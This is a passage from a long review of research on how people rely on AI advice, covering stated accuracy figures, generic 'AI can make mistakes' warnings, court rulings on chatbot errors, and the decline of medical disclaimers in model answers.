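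He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI averaged 43% on the same ten applications. By the formula above, a person at that level should expect the AI to be right in about 75% of disagreements, but participants in the main experiment switched to its answer in only about 40%. Overconfidence would explain this gap, but the researchers never asked participants to estimate their own accuracy. If the explanation is correct, a clearer account of the AI's accuracy would not correct people's misjudgment of their own.

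People may also have learned little from a figure of 75% because they already assumed something close to it. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) asked people how well they expected an assistant for finding meeting requests in email to work, and the average answer was 75%. In the dating task, figures of 60% and 70% likewise produced about the same reliance as no figure. But if prior expectations fully explained these results, a stated 60% should have made people more reluctant to follow the model. Perhaps people notice an accuracy figure mainly when it is impressive.

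More detail about the system did not help either. Suresh and colleagues had 175 adults tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, or judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Participants answered some questions alone and saw an AI's recommendation on others, sometimes with four short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy on that kind of image and output for that question. Watching the videos was optional on some questions and compulsory on others.

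Participants followed the AI a little more often when its recommendations came with videos. The only significant increase over the bare recommendation was eight percentage points, in the crowd task with compulsory videos. People who had watched a video tended to follow both correct and incorrect recommendations more often than people who hadn't, but some had chosen to watch and may have differed in other ways. The accuracy stated in the videos ranged from 72% to 93% and did not correlate with how often people followed the AI on that kind of image.

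Across both tasks, people rejected 28.7% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 9.5% of its right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The videos made people accept more recommendations overall, but did not improve that ability or lead them to reject more of the wrong ones.

The researchers had chosen the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than the stated accuracies implied. People therefore scored about 56% on animals and 63% on crowds with the AI's advice, compared with 59% and 72% without it. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, and people had reacted to right and wrong advice in the same way, they would have scored about 77% and 79%.

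Expertise offered limited protection against wrong recommendations. Suresh and colleagues measured it with 22 questions on mathematics, logic and machine learning. Self-description would have been a poor measure, since among people who called themselves machine-learning experts, low scores on the machine-learning questions were more common than either medium or high scores. All five skill groups often followed wrong recommendations, although the 19 people with high scores in both math and machine learning resisted them better than most. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at math rejected wrong advice more often than the others after compulsory videos, but not when they saw the recommendation alone. These groups had only about 30 people each, but the result suggests that some users need numerical skill to benefit from technical information.

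### One percentage, different errors

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions of their email assistant, which highlighted sentences that asked for a meeting. Both versions were right half the time. One rarely highlighted sentences that weren't requests (false positives), such as "Yesterday's meeting was good", but it missed more real requests. The other rarely missed real requests (false negatives), such as "How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?", but it highlighted more sentences that weren't requests.

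On average, people thought the version with few false alarms was less accurate and were less willing to accept it. The researchers had expected people to prefer it, in line with a common belief among software designers. People probably judged it more harshly because they can ignore a needless highlight but have to enter the details of a missed meeting by hand. With a spam filter, false alarms could easily be worse than misses, since a false alarm may hide a job offer while a miss leaves one more advertisement in the inbox.

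An accuracy figure alone doesn't show this difference, and it can be very misleading when one kind of case is rare. If only 5% of emails ask for a meeting, an assistant that never highlights anything is 95% accurate.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested an accuracy indicator, which showed people the assistant's expected accuracy before they began. They set the real accuracy at 50%, well below what people expected. They tested two other techniques: one gave examples of how the assistant recognized requests, and the other let people adjust how readily it highlighted sentences. In studies with 150 and 400 participants, preparing people in these ways increased satisfaction and acceptance for the version with few false alarms. This is useful to a company that wants customers to keep using an imperfect product, but it is weaker evidence about reliance.

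### Test results and a user's own cases

Even an honest figure describes only the cases in a test. Overall accuracy is an average of the AI's accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is:

Overall accuracy = sum over all kinds of case of (share of cases × accuracy on them)

An AI might be right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of difficult ones, as in the 30-case example drawn from Cabrera and colleagues. If difficult cases make up 8% of the test set, the AI can truthfully be reported as about 90% accurate. But the same AI would be right 73% of the time for a user whose cases are one-third difficult, and 63% of the time for a user whose cases are half difficult.

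One model can have several legitimate accuracy figures. Rechkemmer and Yin note that developers can claim different accuracies for a single model by testing it on different sets of cases. A tool that detects fake hotel reviews might do well on last year's fakes and badly on this year's if the people who write them have changed their methods. Users also choose which cases they give an AI. A moderator who judges the obvious reviews alone and consults the tool only on doubtful ones will probably see a lower accuracy than the developer did.

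Yin and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the training and test data beside the accuracy figure, so that users can judge whether their own cases are similar, but their experiments did not test this. Suresh and colleagues made videos describing the training data and the model's accuracy on the relevant kind of image, but the videos did not improve people's decisions. Users may need more direct help with the comparison, such as a note that a particular photograph is darker than most test photographs.

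Users who check the AI on their own cases don't have to wonder whether the test cases resemble theirs, but they need many cases. An AI that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 out of 20 cases right, or 65% to 95%. A user would need to check about 250 cases to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Few people will check that many for a tool that is supposed to save them time, though an employer might do it once for a whole department.

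### Chatbots with no fixed task

The dating model answered a single question with one of two answers, so anyone with the outcomes could count its errors. A general chatbot has no fixed set of questions, so its accuracy for a particular person depends on what that person asks. Its answers may also run to several paragraphs, some of them right and others wrong.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people delegate to an AI whose accuracy differs between tasks. Their 240 American participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in varying orders. The assistant was right 30% of the time when it judged whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted these levels to create clear contrasts, so they don't reflect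 a real chatbot's measured accuracy. Participants saw no accuracy figure. Each task had ten trials, and in each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

This assistant would be 60% accurate overall for someone who used it equally for all three tasks. It would be 81% accurate for someone who asked about pictures eight times out of ten and about grammar and travel once each, and 39% accurate for someone who asked about grammar eight times and about pictures and travel once each. A company could advertise any of these figures as the assistant's accuracy, depending on which mix of questions it considered typical.

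People also carried their impressions of the assistant across the three tasks. For every ten points higher that someone rated the assistant's chance of being right at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as a mistake because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard is arguably too strict for real products, where skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another. In this experiment, however, the assistant's scripted accuracy levels were unrelated across tasks, so a good impression from the picture questions could only mislead people about its grammar skills.

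Participants were also slow to correct their estimates of the AI's accuracy. The researchers compared each change of belief with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose a user thinks the AI is 70% accurate and holds that belief as firmly as if they had watched it answer ten questions. If the AI gets the next question wrong, the user's estimate should fall to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this case would leave them at about 67%.

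People let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. An overall accuracy figure for a chatbot could therefore do harm in tasks where the chatbot is weak, if people applied the figure to everything they asked. The dating experiments suggest that poor results would eventually make people trust such a figure less, but participants in those experiments received a clear score after 20 similar cases. A chatbot user who moves from grammar to travel to pictures may see only a few results of each kind, often without correct answers to compare them with. Biswas and colleagues recommend, but did not test, separate reliability indicators for each domain. Such indicators would at least give "accuracy" a definite meaning, because a developer can assemble a test set for travel plans but not for everything people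 might ask.

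## General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

A company that cannot give a meaningful accuracy figure for a chatbot can still warn users that the chatbot makes mistakes. The best-known example is the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Users can't tell from this warning which answers are wrong, so it can help only by leading them to read more closely or look things up.

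Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. The experiments are hard to compare, partly because they measured different things. Some recorded whether people changed an answer or asked for help. In others, people rated how accurate an answer seemed or said whether they intended to check it.

### A trial with medical students

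Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short patient cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback, and the rest saw the feedback alone.

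Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, meaning that the odds of switching (switches divided by non-switches) were about 9% higher with the warning. The 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59, which corresponds to students switching between about 8% and 32% of the time with the warning, if they switched 15.3% of the time without it. The warning could therefore have halved ChatGPT's influence or doubled it, although the paper's title says that the warnings "fail". A trial would need roughly 600 independent decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%. This one had about 280 per group, if the groups were equal in size.

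A larger trial of the same design would still not show whether reliance became more appropriate. The researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong. Students could have had good reasons either to switch or to keep their answer, which means researchers could not count cases of over-reliance or under-reliance. The design does isolate how much ChatGPT's opinion sways people when the evidence is balanced.

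Students also took little advice to begin with. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Because students had only two options, this figure is the share of decisions on which they switched. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that further warnings had little effect. That is possible, although a rate of 15% could still have fallen. Students may also have resisted the advice because they had just committed to a diagnosis and could find support for it in the case.

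The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .059).

### Reasoning questions and jars of beans

The most favorable evidence on decisions comes from the experiment by Bo and colleagues. In it, 400 American online workers answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The disclaimer reminded them to check the advice and adapt it to their own problem, since the chatbot "may not have complete information about your context".

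A second group saw advice with colored highlights on the words that the model had been least certain of when it generated them. A third group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work it out. A fourth group saw the plain advice. Each group had about 100 people, and each person answered two questions per task. On the reasoning questions, the researchers made half of the advice wrong.

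The table shows how often people followed helpful advice (relative AI reliance), how often they rejected unhelpful advice (relative self-reliance), and the ratio that combines the two. For the estimates, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it.

| Task and group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
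| Reasoning, disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Reasoning, highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Reasoning, answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Estimation, plain advice | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Estimation, disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 |

On the reasoning questions, the disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio (p = .04). People who saw it followed unhelpful advice less often (44% of the time instead of 56%) and helpful advice slightly more often, whereas general caution would have reduced both. In signal detection terms, sensitivity to the difference between helpful and unhelpful advice (d′) rose from 0.26 to 0.70, while the general tendency to accept advice (c) changed little, from −0.28 to −0.20. The other two interventions made people reject more unhelpful advice, but those people also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice.

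The estimates show the opposite pattern. People who saw the disclaimer followed less advice of both kinds, so d′ barely changed (0.56 and 0.57) while c moved from −0.56 to −0.36. Under a stricter cutoff, which counts only people who adopted the AI's number almost exactly, the disclaimer significantly reduced how often people adopted unhelpful advice, from 32% to 21%. They also adopted helpful advice less often, 39% instead of 47%, though this difference could be due to chance. The ratio did not improve significantly at any cutoff.

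Bo and colleagues suggest that on the reasoning questions the disclaimer slowed people just enough to interrupt a habit of accepting the AI's answer. They also note that the advice on the estimates was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. Another possible reason is that a reminder to verify helps only when people can check the answer. They can test a logical argument by rereading the passage, but to check an estimate of 500 chickpeas they have only a photograph in which many of the chickpeas are hidden.

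The result on the reasoning questions is based on few answers. Participants were right 36% of the time before they saw any advice, so of about 200 answers in each group, only about 64 involved a wrong first answer and right advice. The rise from 66% to 71% amounts to about three answers. The drop in how often participants followed unhelpful advice amounts to about 13 answers out of 110. Everyone also answered the same two reasoning questions, so a quirk of either one could have influenced the result.

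The result could also be due to chance. The experiment tested three interventions on two tasks, so there were six opportunities to find a significant ratio. If none of the interventions worked and the six tests were independent, at least one would appear to work about 26% of the time. The disclaimer also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Across all four groups, people answered 46.1% of the reasoning questions correctly after seeing the advice. They would have answered 62.1% correctly if they had always chosen the right answer when either their initial answer or the advice was right.

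One other result does suggest that the disclaimer encouraged people to evaluate the advice. On the reasoning questions, people who saw the disclaimer and switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right. No other group showed this difference. Across all groups combined, people gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones.

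The high error rate in the advice matters mainly for the estimates, where the disclaimer made people more cautious but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. If the two kinds were equally common, the rates in the table would give 59.5% correct reliance decisions without the disclaimer and 60.5% with it. If 90% of the advice were helpful, and the table's rates for each kind still held, the disclaimer would reduce correct decisions from 75.9% to 71.3%.

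### Warnings in classrooms

Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as finding that a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect guidance. Bo, Kumar and colleagues ran that experiment, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), in a databases course at a Canadian university. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the tutor to end every response to some students with a disclaimer, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

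The tutor handled the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 points out of 1 when they revised their answers, yet their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 points and the others lost 0.14, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .06). Students could select several options. Those who saw the disclaimers changed an average of 1.04 selections, compared with 1.26 for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .19).

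This evidence is weaker than the later citation suggests. The classroom paper's abstract says only that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" over-reliance, although its discussion states that they improved performance. Even a firm result would have been ambiguous, because when a tutor mostly misleads people, anything that makes them ignore it will raise their scores. The tutor's conversations also varied between students, and instructing it to write disclaimers could have changed the rest of its replies.

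The clearest difference was in the length of students' messages to the tutor. Students who saw disclaimers wrote an average of 26 words per message, compared with 22 for the others (p = .03). Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the disclaimers may have led students to add more explanation and detail to their questions.

A warning also changed how pupils at a Tokyo school used a tutoring system, this time one that made no errors. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026), 252 seventh-grade pupils practiced solving equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox, who gave hints and feedback. The researchers had written all of Maddox's messages in advance.

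Three times during the exercise, some pupils saw a pop-up that said "Maddox can make mistakes, so be careful to read his messages thoughtfully" and asked them to think critically about his guidance. The others saw a pop-up that said "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Because both groups were interrupted in the same way and given much the same advice to read carefully, the comparison isolates the effect of the words "can make mistakes" unusually well.

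Pupils who saw the pop-up warning asked for more hints per step than those who did not (1.09 and 0.75, p = .02). The two groups had similar error rates (0.49 and 0.46 per step) and took a similar amount of time. The hints came from Maddox, so the warning, oddly, led pupils to turn more often to the source they had been warned about.

Nagashima and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra hint requests. Pupils may have distrusted one message and asked for another to clarify it, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. They also acknowledge that pupils can request hints frequently to avoid effort. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra hints helped anyone learn. It also doesn't show whether the warning helped pupils catch errors, because every hint was correct.

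### Ratings of accuracy and trust

In other experiments, people judged an AI's output but made no decision based on it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions, each with an answer by GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication (a "minor hallucination") and six contained an obvious one (a "major hallucination"). In one set of answers, the minor version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", and the major version changed it to a "brilliant shade of neon green" and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

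About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the person rated it 1 or 2.

| Measure | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
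| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Detected, no warning | n/a | 25% | 48% |
| Detected, warning | n/a | 32% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and did not change ratings of true ones, as a useful warning should. The sample was fairly large, but the effect was small. Out of 12 false answers, people who saw the warning detected about one more than people who did not. Even with the warning, people detected fewer than 40% of the subtle fabrications, the share they would have detected by choosing ratings at random.

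Two features of the experiment probably made the warning more effective. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so suspicion was usually justified. The researchers also asked participants to rate the accuracy of the answers, so they were already looking for errors. People using a chatbot to plan a trip or draft a letter have no such prompt. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants were relatively educated and comfortable with technology, and may therefore have been better than most people at telling true answers from false ones.

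Before rating each answer, participants could also click buttons to like, dislike or share it. These clicks are closer to behavior than the ratings are, though the sharing was simulated. The warning increased dislikes of false answers but had no detectable effect on likes or shares. People may like or share an answer because it is entertaining, whatever they think of its accuracy.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer had almost no effect on how people rated a chatbot and its answers. In October 2023, 508 German adults read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI answered a user's questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that there could be problems with the quality of its information. Everyone then rated ChatAI's trustworthiness and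 objectivity and the credibility of what it wrote.

The disclaimer accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings, 0.4% in credibility and 1% in objectivity. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, and it was smaller than the minimum effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots accounted for about 23% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings.

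Many participants may have paid little attention to the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had read about the chatbot's data sources. But excluding them from the analysis made no real difference to the results. Greussing and colleagues suspect that the disclaimer was too generic, or that the chatbot's answers agreed with what people already believed. They also point to mixed results in other recent research on disclaimers and AI-written text. For example, *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how disclaimers affect readers' perceptions of scientific information written by AI.

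Everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct, so if the disclaimer had reduced its credibility, people would have been doubting true statements. The lack of an effect is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the disclaimer did not make people distrust the chatbot in general, but it doesn't show whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone notice a false statement.

### Intentions to check

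Intentions to check an answer are closer to actual decisions than ratings are, although people often don't do what they say they will. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, surveyed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Each person saw screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and another about sleep and fatigue. Half also saw a short panel under each answer. It warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuited to the person's circumstances, and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals where appropriate. Labels next to the panel, such as "authoritative source A", did not identify any real source.

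People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to check the answers (an average of 4.72 on a seven-point scale, against 4.41 among the others). They also rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy (5.20 against 5.39). Their intention to rely on its advice was about the same (4.97 against 5.03).

The only observed behavior was whether people opened an optional panel labeled "source information" below the survey questions. Among those who had seen the safety cues, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 1.76 (95% interval 0.95 to 3.27), so the evidence for an effect is suggestive at best. Everyone had also just answered questions about checking sources, which may have made them more likely to open the panel. Yu and colleagues treat opening it as a sign of curiosity, not as real verification.

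They also report an improvement in "trust calibration", which they calculated by subtracting people's intention to check from their intention to rely. The name is misleading because trust is well calibrated when it matches the AI's accuracy, and this measure doesn't take into account whether the answers were right. Most of the improvement is just the rise in the intention to check. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the source labels, which might have made the answers look better supported than they were.

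Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that a warning about AI as a source raised skepticism but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, cited by Blanchard and colleagues). An early version of the paper reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced how people reasoned. The researchers compared the warning, shown before the article, with a correction of the article's content, shown afterward.

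Correcting the article afterward reduced its influence, according to the Royal Society, which published the study. The correction had the advantage of addressing the content that had misled people, but someone first had to know what was wrong. That is rarely possible for a chatbot's answers to millions of different questions.

### Why the results differ

The table groups the experiments by the kind of outcome they measured. It also shows how much of the AI's output was wrong, since a warning can help people catch errors only if the output contains some.

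| Experiment | Outcome | AI output | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Behavior: switching diagnosis | No clearly right answer | None detected |
| Bo and colleagues, reasoning | Behavior: following advice | Half wrong | Reliance became more selective |
| Bo and colleagues, estimation | Behavior: following advice | Good and bad estimates | Less reliance, no more selective |
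| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Behavior: revising an answer | Often unhelpful or misleading | Smaller loss of marks, uncertain |
| Nagashima and colleagues | Behavior: asking for hints | All correct | More hints requested |
| Spearing and colleagues | Reasoning about an article's topic | Misleading | More skepticism, similar influence |
| Nahar and colleagues | Ratings of accuracy | Two-thirds false | Lower ratings for false answers only |
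| Greussing and colleagues | Ratings of trust and credibility | All correct | None of meaningful size |
| Yu and colleagues | Intention to check | Cautious general advice | Stronger intention |

The results of the medical trial and the experiment with reasoning questions are statistically compatible, although they appear to disagree about whether warnings work. On the reasoning questions, the disclaimer multiplied the odds of following unhelpful advice by about 0.6, and the odds of following advice of any kind by about 0.8. Both figures fall well inside the medical trial's interval of 0.46 to 2.59. The medical trial also counted only how often students switched, and its cases had no right answers, so it could not have shown whether the warning made students better at judging advice.

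The two experiments differ in several ways, so any real difference between their results can't be attributed to a single cause. One warning said that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the other told people to verify the answer and adapt it to their own problem. The medical students were judging cases in their own field and rarely took the advice, while the online workers were struggling with unfamiliar puzzles and took more than half of it. Many people in both experiments had probably seen ChatGPT's own warning before, including those in the groups that were shown no warning.

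The type of outcome doesn't explain the pattern either. Pupils in Tokyo changed their behavior and German adults barely changed their ratings, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings affected only the ratings and intentions people report.

A better explanation may be that warnings helped only when people could recognize an error once they looked for one. The two experiments in which a warning made people more selective used logical arguments that they could reread and false statements that were often absurd. Warnings had no such benefit where the output was entirely correct, where the evidence was deliberately balanced or where the beans were hidden. This fits the idea that a general warning motivates people to check but gives them no information, so it helps only those who can already find the error.

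The explanation is still a guess made after seeing the results. Only Bo and colleagues tested the same warning on two tasks, and those tasks differed in several other ways. A proper test would show the same warning within one task, with some errors that people can check and some that they can't. It would also use advice that is right about as often as a current chatbot's, because an experiment in which half or two-thirds of the advice is wrong hides most of the harm of making people doubt correct advice.

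## Why companies post general warnings and how people read them

General warnings seldom help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the main chatbots display them. The warnings cost companies almost nothing, and companies can point to them when an error causes trouble. Most readers already know the information in these warnings.

### The wording on screen

OpenAI and Google have both shortened their warnings over the years.

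| Chatbot | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." |
| Google's Bard, now Gemini | "Bard may display inaccurate info, including about people, so double-check its responses" | "Gemini is AI and can make mistakes" |

The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) called ChatGPT's earlier warning "clearly inadequate" soon after a lawyer submitted ChatGPT-invented cases to a court. He objected that, besides getting facts wrong, the chatbot invents new details to support its first error.

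The Bard line appears in Microsoft's *Google Bard*, one of a set of design examples. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes a persistent footnote that Gemini had for a time, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, on the personal blog 500 Yojanas, describes the newer notice as tiny and at the very bottom of the screen. OpenAI and Google both dropped the words about people, which had given users at least a hint of where errors might be. OpenAI also added an instruction to check to ChatGPT's warning, while Google seems to have removed the one in Gemini's.

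The companies publish more specific advice elsewhere, but users have to leave the conversation to find it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* tells parents that invented answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the typical errors. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* gives a similar warning about quotations that look authoritative, and Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

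The short warning has become so standard that a product team can plan for it before anyone has written it. In January 2026 ngrato, a contributor to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opened a task titled "Disclaimer - Assistant can make mistakes", gave it top priority, and noted that no design or official text could be found.

### Contracts and court cases

The same message appears in the contracts that users accept. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and not to treat it as "a sole source of truth". OpenAI provides the service "as is" and, as far as local law allows, caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who paid $20 a month for the full year, the cap is $240. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes similar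 terms from Anthropic, under which customers' use of its services is "solely at your own risk".

Two rulings give some idea of how well general warnings protect a company in a dispute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. It refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot.

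The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have checked the answer. The tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

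The tribunal's ruling does not mention any warning attached to the chatbot, so it is unclear whether one would have helped Air Canada. The airline also tried to rely on terms in its fare rules, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court did weigh the warnings. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely told him the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no damage.

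The warnings supported two of these grounds. The court said Riehl had received "repeated disclaimers" that mistaken output was a real possibility, so a reasonable user like him would have tried to verify the claim before believing it. It also counted "robust and recurrent warnings" as part of the reasonable care OpenAI had taken, in a passage quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

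But the general warnings were only part of what Riehl knew. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link he gave it and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. He had a copy of the real complaint, and he had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the summary was false. He might have done so without any disclaimer, which means a warning can help a company in court even if it changed nobody's mind.

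Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant who "showed more awareness that it was circulating false information". The court disagreed, reasoning that if knowing a product can err were enough to prove negligence, a company would be liable for every error, however careful it had been.

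The two results are compatible. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl did not believe it and Walters lost nothing. The cases also came from different countries and concerned different legal wrongs. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that such lawsuits have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, but warns that such a weak case offers limited lessons. A harder case would involve a reader who believed the false statement and acted on it.

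Warnings may also lose legal value as AI improves. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to take its output as fact despite any disclaimer. A court might then find it harder to say that a reasonable reader would not have believed the output.

For professionals, a warning mainly confirms that checking is their job. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. They conclude that the protection disclosure gives an organization "appears limited".

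### Disclaimers inside medical answers

Models sometimes write disclaimers in their answers, such as "I am an AI and not a doctor", which are separate from the line under the text box. These disclaimers have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

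The years are when the models were released. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025. The figure for 2022 comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The mix of companies also changed from year to year, but the rate fell within each company that had a 2025 model in the test, so the changing mix cannot explain the whole decline.

| Company | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
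| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3: 0% |

The result for medical images is less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their rates for individual models don't fit the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to about 26% of those about mammograms and skin photographs. A plain average over the four 2025 models and three kinds of image is about 10%, which would still be a fall of about half.

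The count also excludes advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician", because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, not the chatbots' websites, so they did not see the general warning on the screen. A ChatGPT user could have received an answer with no disclaimer and still seen "ChatGPT can make mistakes" below it.

A later study suggests how much it matters whether "see a doctor" counts as a disclaimer. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% carried a disclaimer, but 85% recommended professional help. The 11% does not show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because they counted any AI or medical disclaimer and asked only about mental health. In the earlier study, 12.6% of mental health answers across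 all years had a disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case, but they did not test whether disclaimers help readers make better decisions. In the image tests, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so some of the decline in disclaimers may have accompanied improvements in accuracy. The study did not examine whether disclaimers had disappeared mainly from wrong answers, which would be more worrying.

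### What readers already know

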